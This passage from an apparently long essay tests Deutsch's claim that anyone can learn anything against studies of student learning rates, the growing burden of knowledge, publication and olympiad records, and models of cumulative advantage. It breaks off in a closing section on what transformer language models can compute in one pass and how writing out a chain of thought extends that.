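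Suppose a pupil needs 30 hours to learn fractions, the school allows 20, and the pupil gives up after 15. The pupil has spent half the time needed. More lessons would make no difference, because the pupil would still stop at 15 hours, but better teaching might cut the time needed to 20 hours and raise the fraction to three-quarters. Deutsch's claim that Brett Hall will never learn Mandarin because he will never want it enough is about perseverance, while the reply that people have limited resources is about the time needed.

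Researchers can measure learning time fairly directly. Gettinger and White (1979), in *Which is the stronger correlate of school learning?*, counted the trials that pupils needed to master single units of material from six school subjects.

The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom (1978) estimated that slow learners take about five times as long as fast learners at the start of a series of learning tasks. He thought this gap would shrink under mastery learning, in which pupils who fall short on a unit get feedback, individual help and extra time until they reach the required standard. In a typical study, about 80 per cent of a mastery class reached the level that only the top 20 per cent reached under ordinary teaching, and the extra work took 10 to 15 per cent more time. As the series went on, the pupils' learning rates became so similar that the differences were detectable only with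 very exact timing. Bloom concluded that "what any person in the world can learn, almost all persons can learn" under the right conditions.

If Bloom was right, much of the difference between slow and fast learners comes from gaps in earlier learning. But his results are limited because a mastery class has a fixed standard. A fast learner who reaches it early might have learned twice as much in the same time, and the test wouldn't show it. Bloom also thought that 2 or 3 per cent of people have difficulties that might put them outside the theory, and that another 1 or 2 per cent learn in "such unusually capable ways" that they might be outside it too. Many research mathematicians presumably come from the second group.

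Other researchers doubted that the differences in learning speed faded at all. Marshall Arlin, who timed pupils in mastery classes in the early 1980s, found that the slower ones kept needing considerably more time. Both sides had small samples and coarse measures of time, and the argument stalled until software began recording every answer students gave.

### Similar gains from each attempt

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, analysed 1.3 million such answers from 6,946 students. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science and language courses from late elementary school to college. The students used tutoring programs, educational games and online courses. The team had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*.

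The researchers used models that divide each course into knowledge components, which are small skills that students can practise separately. To work out 30 − 2 × 8, for instance, a student has to know that multiplication comes first. That component isn't needed for 2 × 8 − 30, because working from left to right gives the correct answer. Each task that calls for a component counts as one practice opportunity. The software responds to mistakes immediately, explains the step if the student asks, and encourages or requires the student to enter or see a correct response before going on. Only the first attempt at a task counts towards the student's accuracy.

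Percentages are a poor scale for comparing learning rates, since a student who already gets 98 per cent right has almost no room to improve. Koedinger and colleagues used log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The log odds are 0 at 50 per cent, about 0.62 at 65 per cent and about 1.39 at 80 per cent. The model is a straight line on this scale:

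log odds of a right answer = (θ + θᵢ + βₖ) + (δ + δᵢ + γₖ) × *T*

Here *T* is the number of opportunities that student *i* has already had to practise component *k*. The first bracket gives the starting level, made up of an overall average θ, an adjustment θᵢ for the student and an adjustment βₖ for the component. The second bracket gives the learning rate in the same way, with δᵢ as the adjustment for the student. If some students learn much faster than others, δᵢ should vary a lot.

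The typical student got about 65 per cent right at the first opportunity, even after lectures or readings on the topic. Each opportunity added about 0.1 log odds, or 2.5 percentage points. Students typically needed about seven opportunities to reach 80 per cent, which the researchers counted as mastery.

Students started at very different levels but learned at much more similar rates. A typical student in the lower half started at 55 per cent and one in the upper half at 75 per cent. If both learned at the same rate, the first would need about 13 opportunities to reach mastery and the second about 4. With the same starting level, a typical slower learner would need about 8 opportunities and a typical faster learner about 7.

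To test whether the model could detect real differences between students, Koedinger and colleagues ran it on artificial data in which students learned at widely different rates, and it detected them. It also found large differences between components, whose learning rates varied about seven times as much as students' did. In 12 of the 27 datasets, one standard statistical criterion favoured a simpler model in which all students learn at the same rate, though another favoured the simpler model in only six.

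This similarity is surprising even if background knowledge is what matters, because students with more of it ought to learn faster. Koedinger and colleagues suggest that students can often learn the same skill by different routes. One student might follow an algebra example by understanding how to subtract negative numbers, and another by picturing a number line. Languages offer fewer alternative routes because learners must memorise many arbitrary facts, and learning rates did vary more in languages than in mathematics or science.

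Learning speed varied most in a course on Chinese vocabulary. This counts slightly against Deutsch's example of Mandarin, since it suggests that even people who want to learn the language may learn it at different speeds. But the estimate is uncertain, because no student practised any one component more than four times.

Koedinger and colleagues drew a conclusion almost as strong as Deutsch's. They wrote that anyone who has good learning conditions and does the necessary practice will master advanced calculus, and that "anyone can learn anything they want". None of the 27 datasets followed students from arithmetic to advanced calculus, so they were extrapolating from many short stretches of learning.

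### Replications

*Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) applied the model to more than 15,000 students working on six topics in school geometry. All three researchers work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring software the students used. Students' learning rates were again much more alike than their starting levels, but how alike they were depended on the topic. If we compare the reported spread with the average rate, students at the 75th percentile learned about 4 per cent faster than those at the 25th on the area of composite figures, and about 30 per cent faster on the parts of quadrilaterals. Simpson and colleagues warn that the model is new and gave very uncertain estimates of the average starting level.

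*Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among 7,161 students on a platform where AI writes both the list of components and the exercises. The results were very close to the original ones.

| Practice opportunities needed to reach 80% | Koedinger and colleagues | Beauchesne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
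| Low starting knowledge, average learning rate | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| High starting knowledge, average learning rate | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Slow learning rate, average starting knowledge | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Fast learning rate, average starting knowledge | 6.9 | 7.0 |

This study also came from the company behind the software. To measure learning, Beauchesne and colleagues had to leave out a student's answers on any component the student had practised fewer than five times, which removed about four-fifths of the answers and almost half of the students. The results therefore include few people who gave up quickly, some of whom may have done so because they were learning slowly.

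*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzed more than 612,000 student interactions with an online college chemistry course. Students who arrived with weak mathematics knew less at the start of topics that involve a lot of mathematics, but they improved at nearly the same rate as other students.

### What happens before the first exercise

Justin Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, makes two objections, drawing partly on his experience of teaching calculus to unusually young students. The first is that the learning rates aren't very similar. According to Skycak, students at the 75th percentile gain about 1.5 times as much per opportunity as students at the 25th in percentage points, and about twice as much in log odds. The first figure matches the study's results, but the second is hard to reconcile with them. The median learning rate was 0.09 log odds and the middle half of students typically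 covered a range of 0.018, which makes the faster group only about 1.2 times as fast. (These are medians across datasets, so individual courses could differ more.)

His second, stronger objection is that the model begins at the first exercise, after the student has read the text or heard the lecture. Suppose two students know equally little beforehand, but one understands the lecture much better. That student might start the exercises at 75 per cent and need three or four to reach 80, while the other starts at 55 per cent and needs 13. Most people would say the first student learned faster, but the model gives both a learning rate of about 0.08 or 0.09 log odds and counts the difference as initial knowledge.

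Koedinger and colleagues attribute differences in starting level to practice students had before the course, such as a child discussing fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They propose testing this by counting these earlier chances to practice, which nobody had done for their students. Until someone does, the data can't separate what students already knew from what they learned in the lecture.

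Skycak's own evidence comes from students who had mastered the same prerequisites in the same program but needed very different amounts of practice to see why a derivative is the slope of a tangent. In the most extreme case, a boy he calls M prepared for an advanced high-school calculus exam with about 400 problems and an hour of conversation a week for a year. He got the top score of 5, while the five students in Skycak's accelerated class did about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6. M had also talked about mathematics with Skycak every weekend for three years, which may explain part of the difference, and one gifted boy can't show how common such differences are. But M belongs to the small group that Bloom left out of his theory, and we also can't learn much about people like him from Koedinger's comparison of the upper and lower halves of a class.

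An initial gap that comes back with every new topic has much the same effect on a lifetime's learning whether we call it a gap in knowledge or in speed. Someone who always needs 13 exercises where another person needs four will need more than three times as much practice to learn the same material. If the gap comes from missing background knowledge, it should shrink as the slower student catches up, as Bloom claimed. If it comes from how much a student gets out of an explanation, it should persist after both have mastered the same prerequisites, as Skycak says it did in his classes. A good test would follow the same students through a long sequence of topics for several years.

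### Which attempts the model counts

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original data in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. They obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and, with all the answers included, closely reproduced the original results. But they found a further problem, which is that the model fits a straight line both to students who had practised a component only a few times and to students who had practised one more than 300 times.

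Learning curves usually rise quickly and then flatten, so students who keep practising a skill they have already mastered will have similar, nearly flat curves. Long runs of practice also account for much of the data. In one online course, 16 per cent of the runs supplied 80 per cent of the answers. If many students had levelled off during these long runs, differences in how fast they learned at the beginning might not show up in the data.

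Lee and colleagues therefore kept only each student's first ten attempts at each component. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the estimated spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. They also analysed runs of ten attempts or fewer separately from longer runs in nine datasets, and the spread of learning rates was larger for the short runs in all nine.

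In a high-school geometry course with 51 students, for example, the average learning rate in short runs was 0.204 log odds, with a standard deviation of 0.103. If the rates follow a bell curve, a student at the 75th percentile learned about twice as fast as one at the 25th. In long runs from the same course, the average was 0.080 and the standard deviation 0.014, so on the same assumption the student at the 75th percentile learned only about 1.3 times as fast.

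This doesn't prove that the larger ratio is right. Many programs move students on as soon as they master a skill, so the short runs include a disproportionate number of quick successes, as well as students who gave up. Lee and colleagues show that the evidence for near-equality depends on which attempts one counts, but they say explicitly that they have not shown that students learn at very different rates. The later replications used the same kind of straight-line model, so they don't settle the question.

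### From school skills to research mathematics

Together, the studies give good support to a more modest claim. When students in the same course practise well-defined skills with immediate feedback, nearly all of them improve, and those who start behind can usually catch up with more practice. Students in the middle half of a class probably differ by less than a factor of about two in how much they improve with each attempt. That is small compared with the factor of about 23 between six-year-olds and chimpanzees on the oddity task, and it favours Deutsch's view that most people who fail at school mathematics could have learned it.

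However, the studies measure learning per attempt rather than per hour, and a lifetime has a limited number of hours. Students worked at their own pace, so one might take 20 seconds over a problem that takes another two minutes. They could also get hints and worked answers when stuck, so a slower student may have received more teaching in each attempt. Two students could therefore have the same learning rate in Koedinger's sense, improvement per attempt, while one needs several times as long as the other to learn the same material, which is Carroll's measure.

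The standard of 80 per cent is also too low for long arguments. At that accuracy, a student has about a 1 per cent chance of completing a 20-skill proof without a mistake, compared with 82 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy. If students improve by 0.09 log odds per attempt, going from 80 to 99 per cent takes about 36 further attempts, and probably more, since learning curves flatten.

Research mathematics also differs in kind from these courses. Koedinger's method requires someone to divide the subject into components and write exercises for each, which teachers can do only for mathematics that people already understand well. A researcher may work for months without knowing whether an idea is right, and often nobody can say which skill the researcher lacks. A short summary of *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* suggests that learning rates are probably less similar where students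 have to direct their own learning, as researchers mostly do. Skycak thinks the important difference at higher levels is in the ability to generalise from very few examples, which well-designed exercises make less necessary.

Nobody has recorded mathematicians' practice closely enough to tell whether people learn research mathematics at similar or very different rates. Results from fractions and school geometry can't establish that the rates are similar, let alone that anyone could learn anything within a working life.

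### The growing burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that even the fastest learners need more time than they used to before they can contribute something new. He called this the burden of knowledge. If knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, and people can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower field. In a 2009 study of American inventors, Jones found signs of both. The average age at first patent was rising by about seven months per decade, and inventors had become less likely to switch fields between patents and worked in larger teams.

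In a 2010 study of Nobel laureates and other great inventors, Jones found that they began to produce major work at about age 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 at the end. An older population of scientists would also raise the average age of discoveries, but Jones accounted for this and still found that young innovators were achieving less. They did not make up for the late start by achieving more later in life.

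Longer training has other possible causes. In American biomedical research, the average age at which scientists with doctorates won their first major federal grant rose from about 36 in 1980 to about 42 by the 2000s, and competition for money and jobs explains at least part of the rise. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a better test of Jones's idea because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to decades of Soviet work. In 2016 Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis reported that mathematicians then began to work in larger teams, especially in the fields where Soviet mathematics had been strongest. The job market was much the same across fields of mathematics, so the amount of new knowledge is the more likely cause of the difference.

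The burden doesn't always grow. In a 2011 study of Nobel Prizes, Jones and Bruce Weinberg found that physicists did their prizewinning work at younger ages during the quantum revolution of the 1920s and 1930s. At the peak, nearly a third of prizewinning physicists had done the work by age 30, but by the end of the century hardly any had. Quantum mechanics made much of the older physics less important to learn, so students could reach the frontier quickly. The burden grew again as knowledge built up around the new theory.

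In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch based an optimistic prediction on this kind of change. He argued that theories are becoming deeper as well as more numerous, and that the deeper ones replace so many others that we are moving *towards* a time when one person could understand everything that anyone understands. Jones's findings concern how long people take to make a discovery, which requires detailed knowledge that Deutsch would not count as understanding, so they don't directly refute him. But they do show that for most of the twentieth century, new theories did not simplify science fast enough to get researchers to the frontier any sooner.

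The change is also slow. If the starting age of great innovators kept rising from 31 by eight years per century, it would take more than 400 years to reach 65. Knowledge would have to grow much faster, or stop becoming simpler to learn, before the burden alone closed a subject to the quickest learners. Slower learners would be shut out earlier.

### A budget of 100,000 hours

A person who studies full time, or 2,000 hours a year, will study for 100,000 hours in 50 years. Suppose a subject takes a fast learner 20,000 hours, or ten years. Someone six times slower would need 120,000 hours and would run out of time after learning five-sixths of the subject. The next table shows the years of full-time study for subjects of three sizes. All the numbers are illustrative.

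| Hours a fast learner needs | Fast learner | Half as fast | One-sixth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| 20,000 | 10 years | 20 years | 60 years |
| 60,000 | 30 years | 60 years | 180 years |

A subject is out of the slower learner's reach when the hours the faster learner needs, multiplied by the ratio between their speeds, exceed 100,000. With a ratio of six, this rules out subjects that take the faster learner more than about 16,700 hours, and with a ratio of two, more than 50,000. So even if adults differ only by the factor of two that the geometry course suggests, there could be subjects that one healthy adult can learn and another can't, though they would have to take the faster person more than half a working life.

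Nobody has measured a ratio of six between adults learning an advanced subject. Bloom's five-to-one ratio describes pupils at the start of a series of tasks, and he reported that it shrank. M needed a tenth as many problems as Skycak's class, but he was exceptional. The figure of 20,000 hours for the size of the subject is twice the psychologist Anders Ericsson's estimate of the practice needed for high-level expertise, which isn't absurd for a field in which people study for a decade before doing important work. Learning time also depends on how fast the learner gets through examples, so a machine might need many more examples than a person and still finish the subject sooner.

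Deutsch could object that whole subjects, like single explanations, can get shorter. Ordinary teenagers now learn calculus, which was at the frontier of mathematics in the seventeenth century. A subject that takes 120,000 hours today might take 30,000 in a century, which would help the people alive then. The budget also applies only if someone has to learn the whole subject. A person who wants to understand one theorem can often skip most of the field around it, though not the concepts the proof depends on.

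Forgetting further limits how much people can learn in a lifetime. *Individual differences in learning efficiency* (2019) describes how people who learn more slowly also tend to remember less afterwards. If everyone lost 5 per cent of what they know each year, the fast learner would take about 14 years to master the 20,000-hour subject instead of ten. Someone half as fast would add the equivalent of 1,000 of the fast learner's hours each year, but at 20,000 hours they would also lose 1,000 a year, so they would get ever closer to mastering the subject without ever doing so. Someone one-sixth as fast would level off at a third of the subject.

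In this example, living for 500 years would not help either of the slower learners. The 5 per cent is a guess, and the example is too pessimistic in one respect, because people relearn things faster than they first learned them and remember what they use often. But it shows that a longer life cannot always substitute for a better memory. Written notes can replace some of what a person forgets, as long as the person still knows enough to understand them.

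## Records of achievement in mathematics and science

If people differ in how much they can learn and do in a lifetime, the difference should show in what they produce. In 1926 the American mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers listed under each author in ten years of *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of chemical research. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². According to this rule, now called Lotka's law, for every 100 authors with one paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

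A few of the authors in Lotka's data published far more than that. *Limit Shape of the Generalized Inverse Gaussian-Poisson Distribution* (2023) gives the five highest totals as 95, 107, 109, 114 and 346. The author with 346 papers, who published about one every eleven days for ten years, was probably the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden. His best-known discovery was a class of protective enzymes in the blood, which later proved not to exist. A long list of papers is therefore weak evidence that someone understands a subject well.

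Researchers still find similar patterns. *Scientometric Analysis of the German IR Community within TREC & CLEF* (2025) estimated an exponent close to Lotka's for German researchers working on search engines. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) found strong inequality among authors at computing conferences between 2010 and 2024.

Lotka's count includes many people who wrote one paper and then left research. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) covers only established researchers, 26,876 Brazilians who had held a competitive national fellowship and had published at least ten articles over ten years or more. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts form a bell curve, fitted the data much better than Lotka's law. On the fitted curve, the median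 researcher has 68 articles. Even in this select group, someone two standard deviations above the median has about 305 articles, roughly 20 times as many as someone two below, who has about 15.

### Olympiad scores and later careers

Publication counts measure what people produced but not how they differed beforehand. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) uses an earlier measure, the scores of teenagers at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each country can send up to six secondary-school students to this annual contest. They have nine hours over two days to solve six new problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42.

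Agarwal and Gaule followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They matched the names with databases of doctoral theses and publications, and with lists of Fields medallists and speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where an invitation to speak is a mark of distinction. About 22 per cent had earned doctorates in mathematics, 1 per cent had spoken at the congress, and 0.2 per cent, or roughly nine people, had won the Fields Medal.

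Higher scorers did better on every measure. Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations, after adjusting for country and year. If these effects compound, a participant who scored 20 points more than another would have about 1.7 times as many publications and about 2.3 times as many citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easy ones.

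This is a strong result for a nine-hour test, especially since research is so different from an olympiad, where contestants know that every problem has a solution and can't consult books or colleagues. The medal itself doesn't seem to help contestants start a research career. When Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who scored just above and just below a medal cut-off, those with the better medal were no more likely to go on to a doctorate.

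Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists with about 89,000 people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1990 and 2010. An olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of the ten best doctoral programmes. This ratio is uncertain because the comparison included only 145 gold medallists with doctorates, and so few people win the Fields Medal that one or two more winners in either group would change the ratio noticeably.

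The ratio also exaggerates the difference between the mathematicians. The International Mathematical Union awards only two to four Fields Medals every four years, all to people under 40, so a mathematician slightly behind the winners gets no medal. The age limit favours those who start early, as olympiad contestants do.

Suppose that mathematicians' achievements follow a bell curve and that the medal goes to anyone more than four standard deviations above the average. About one mathematician in 31,600 would win. In a second group with an average one standard deviation higher, about one in 740 would win, 43 times the rate. Yet if we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the first group would have achieved more about a quarter of the time. A fiftyfold difference in prizes can therefore reflect a much smaller difference in the work. Agarwal and Gaule's figures fit this,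 since medallists were much further ahead in top honours than in papers or citations.

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) extended the comparison to the olympiads in physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. Medallists from these four contests and the mathematics olympiad, about 1,000 students a year, go on to win 10 per cent of the world's most prestigious science prizes. About 3 per cent of gold medallists in mathematics win such a prize, 60 times the rate among alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An earlier draft (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) gave lower figures of 5 per cent of prizes and 1.8 per cent of gold medallists, so the results depend on how one counts.

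According to the draft, mathematics olympiad contestants had won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than the physics or informatics contestants had won in all fields. The biology contestants had won none. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems may test a more general ability, or that mathematics contests reach more students because they require only pen and paper. About 97 per cent of gold medallists in mathematics never win a major prize, and about 90 per cent of the prizes go to people who never won an olympiad medal.

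### Differences within the top 1 per cent

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It found its participants by having children under 13 who had scored in the top few per cent on ordinary school tests sit college entrance exams, such as the SAT (Lubinski, Webb et al., 2001). Nearly all of these children would have got top marks on an ordinary test, but on an exam meant for students about to leave school, their scores varied almost as widely as those of the older students.

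In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) review outcomes for more than 2,300 people, all in the top 1 per cent for their age, whom they divided into quarters by SAT score. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific publication, a patent or a high income. In 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow found similar differences among people with the same level of education from universities of similar standing. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops making a difference.

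The study also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By mid-career, 44 per cent had doctorates, compared with under 2 per cent of Americans in general, and 15 per cent had patents, compared with about 1 per cent. But only 24 per cent had published a peer-reviewed paper. In a similar group of 259 people from a programme at Duke University, one had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court and another played poker for a living. Many people who could probably have done research chose something else, so we can't use their publication records to judge what they were able to understand.

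Interests and effort mattered even among those who chose science. Lubinski and Benbow describe a study that surveyed 714 doctoral students at leading American science and engineering programmes and followed up with them at about age 50. Those who had become leaders in their fields had been more interested in science as students and less interested in other things, and they had given more time to their careers. Deutsch would expect this, because he thinks that what people want to learn largely determines what they learn. His view explains the differences between the quarters less easily, since all of those children were already far ahead in school. A defender could reply that a score at 12 also reflects years of earlier interest and teaching.

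### Eight factors multiplied together

In 1957 William Shockley, a physicist who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, proposed an explanation for the great spread in publication counts. (He later promoted eugenics, which his model neither needs nor supports.) *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's essay, explains the idea. To publish a paper, a researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes that the journal wants. A failure at any stage means no paper, so Shockley multiplied the eight chances of success:

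rate of publishing ∝ *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*₈

Someone who is 50 per cent better than average on every factor will publish about 26 times as much as the average researcher (1.5⁸ ≈ 26). The table shows other cases.

| Researcher's level on the eight factors | Output compared with average |
|---|---|
| 10% better on all eight | 2.1 times |
| 30% better on all eight | 8.2 times |
| 50% better on all eight | 25.6 times |
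| 50% better on four, average on four | 5.1 times |
| 50% better on seven, 90% worse on one | 1.7 times |

The last row shows how much one weakness can reduce output. A brilliant researcher who rarely finishes a manuscript may publish little more than an average researcher.

The model also explains the lognormal curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend to form a bell curve. Eight independent factors would each need to vary by only about 30 per cent up or down to produce the spread that Frota and colleagues found in Brazil. A reader of the essay worked out that if half of all researchers are above average on each factor, only one in 256 is above average on all eight.

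If Shockley was right, a researcher who publishes 26 times as much as a colleague need not be 26 times better in any mental respect. This is consistent with the position of Deutsch, who accepts that people differ enormously in what they achieve but not that they have different kinds of mind. It also supports his critics, because it shows how modest practical differences can combine into a very large one. Errors in a long chain of reasoning compound in the same way.

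However, nobody has measured all eight factors in a large group of researchers to see whether their product predicts output. Readers of the essay also point out that researchers can share the work. Someone who writes badly can work with someone who writes well, so only the team as a whole needs every skill. And at least two of the factors, submitting the paper and persisting after criticism, depend more on coping with rejection than on understanding.

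### Success that leads to more success

Cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely, can produce the same kind of spread through a very different process. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same work, and that this recognition then brings them money, students and time. He called this form of cumulative advantage the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more.

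Cumulative advantage can produce large differences in output between equally able researchers. Suppose two such researchers have one paper each, and each one's chance of writing the next paper is proportional to the number they already have. When they have 100 papers between them, every split from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1 is equally likely. So there is about an even chance that luck alone has given one of them at least three times as many papers as the other.

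There is good evidence for such effects. In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed it. The reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding.

Frota and colleagues looked for signs of cumulative advantage in publication counts. If every researcher published at a steady personal rate, someone who wrote six papers a year would always have three times as many as someone who wrote two, so inequality would stay the same throughout their careers. With cumulative advantage, inequality should grow. Frota and colleagues measured it with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of papers and approaches 1 when one person has them all. The index rose steadily with the number of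 years since researchers earned their doctorates.

But it rose by only 0.019 per decade, so three decades of research would add less than 0.06 to an overall level of about 0.4. Most of the inequality must come from another source or from advantages that people gained very early, perhaps before they won the fellowship. The comparison is also indirect, because Frota and colleagues compared different people at different career stages instead of following the same people over time.

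Luck affects single discoveries too. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues reported that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. They reproduced scientists' careers well with a model that multiplies the luck of each idea by a factor that stays constant for each scientist. On this account, both luck and lasting differences between people matter, and a single famous result is weak evidence of how a scientist compares with others.

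### Equal scores and unequal opportunities

Agarwal and Gaule's study also gives evidence about opportunity, because it compares participants who had the same score but came from different countries. It found that those from low-income countries went on to publish about 29 per cent less in mathematics than equally high scorers from rich countries, and other mathematicians cited them about 43 per cent less. (The study gives these gaps as 34 and 56 per cent, which are differences in logarithms.) Participants from low-income countries were also 15 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, compared with a rate of about 26 per cent among those from rich countries.

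The students had the same olympiad scores, so scores can't explain these differences, but the cause is uncertain. Universities in poorer countries often have less money, and a talented student there may need to take a better-paid job straight away. Agarwal and Gaule also consider whether students from poorer countries train harder for the olympiad, so that the same score overstates their ability. They find this less likely, because training camps and materials are probably better in rich countries.

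The comparison leaves out everyone who never reached the olympiad. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but have won 64 per cent of the gold medals. Many students elsewhere never meet a teacher who can prepare them for olympiad problems. Rich countries have this shortage too. Calaway, an economist, studied mathematics teachers who run clubs and competitions and found that they can identify and develop exceptional students, but that many such students have no mentor.

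Maryam Mirzakhani's career shows how much can depend on timing. As a schoolgirl in Tehran, she did so badly in a mathematics test that she reportedly tore it up and said she would never study the subject again. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) describes how Iran was then starting programmes for gifted students, including olympiad camps. She won olympiad gold medals in 1994 and 1995, the second with a perfect score, and in 2014 she became the first woman to win the Fields Medal. Nobody can know what she would have done without those programmes, but nobody could have predicted her later success from her achievements at 12.

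The same study tested whether better access to training helps by randomly assigning 620 gifted students from 44 countries to either an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, or a textbook and study plan covering the same material. Most of the students were among the top 20 or so in their national competitions. Those assigned to the course scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on the final exam, although about half of them hardly took part and only 15 per cent stayed fully engaged to the end. The estimated gain for those who stayed fully engaged was 0.66 standard deviations.

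So opportunity and perseverance both matter, even for students with obvious talent and cash prizes to aim for. Everything the researchers knew about the students beforehand explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in who persisted. Students who started with higher scores also gained more from the course, so giving everyone the same training can raise the general level and still widen the gaps between people.

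None of these studies separates inherited ability from upbringing and training. The argument from limited resources doesn't depend on this distinction, because it assumes only that individuals differ in practice. A person who never understands a theory because nobody taught them mathematics has still not understood it. But the cause does affect what could change. Deutsch can fairly say that better schools would close the part of the gap due to lack of opportunity, though nobody knows how large that part is.

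### Finding a result and following it

Deutsch's universal explainer can both create explanations and understand them, but records of achievement measure only what people create. People can understand explanations they could not have created. Grigori Perelman, an olympiad gold medallist, posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003. The conjecture, which gives a simple test of whether a closed three-dimensional space is topologically a sphere, had gone unproved for almost a century. Three teams then spent several years checking the proof and writing out the details. Specialists now teach it in graduate courses, so people who could not have found it in a lifetime can learn it in months or years.

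Finding a proof can be much harder than following it. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and each step has three plausible continuations, only one of which works. A reader follows 20 steps, but someone searching by trial and error who can't recognise a dead end until the last step may have to try 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, routes. At a minute per route, this would take more than 6,600 years.

Suppose another mathematician has slightly better judgement and can always rule out one of the two wrong continuations. That leaves 2²⁰, or about a million, routes, which would take two years to search. This small advantage at each step makes an impossible search feasible, but it doesn't change how long either person needs to read the finished proof. Real mathematicians usually notice dead ends much sooner, so the actual ratio between their search times would be far smaller. Still, the example shows how people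 could differ by a factor of thousands in finding proofs and hardly at all in following them.

The difference between proving a theorem and understanding its proof weakens the case that critics of Deutsch can build on prizes and publications. Even if most mathematicians could never have proved the Poincaré conjecture, they might still be able to understand the proof. The records do support the narrower claim that some people, in the time they have, create explanations that others with similar training would not.

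Following a proof also takes resources. A reader of Perelman's proof first needs years of study in geometry and analysis, and may still check every line without seeing why the argument works. The way mathematicians teach one another's results suggests that people differ less in the proofs they can follow than in the proofs they can find. We can't confirm this, because databases record who wrote each proof but not who understood it, so nobody can count proofs understood per reader as Lotka counted papers per author.

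## Tests of what AI systems can do within their own limits

Two mathematicians never have quite the same brain, so comparing their achievements can't show how much minds with equal hardware may differ. AI models allow a cleaner comparison because nearly all the leading language models of recent years are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A proof about what transformers can compute therefore applies to both weak and strong models, and the differences between them must come from size, training and tools.

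### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then processes the lists in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the network updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it, a step called attention, and does further arithmetic on each list. After the last layer, it produces one new token. A longer text gives each layer more work but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

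According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all the known results place the problems that transformers can solve in a single pass within a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if they include components that detect whether most of their inputs are on. Such circuits can multiply very long numbers or count the votes in an election of any size. Theorists believe, but haven't proved, that these circuits can't do certain jobs that sound easier.

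One of these tasks is tracking five cups as someone swaps them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) uses the general form of this problem, combining rearrangements of five objects, as an example. A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 20 rounds for a million swaps. Two million swaps take 21 rounds, and the number keeps growing with the number of swaps, while a network's number of layers is fixed. If the theorists are right, no single network can handle every length. But a network with a hundred layers might have room for 20 rounds, so the theory doesn't predict where any actual model will fail.

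### Writing out the steps

The network can overcome this limit if it can write down intermediate results. It writes the order of the cups after the first swap, reads it back, works out the order after the second swap, and continues through the last swap. Each pass then handles only one swap, and the text serves as memory, like the tape in a Turing machine. Researchers call this text a chain of thought.

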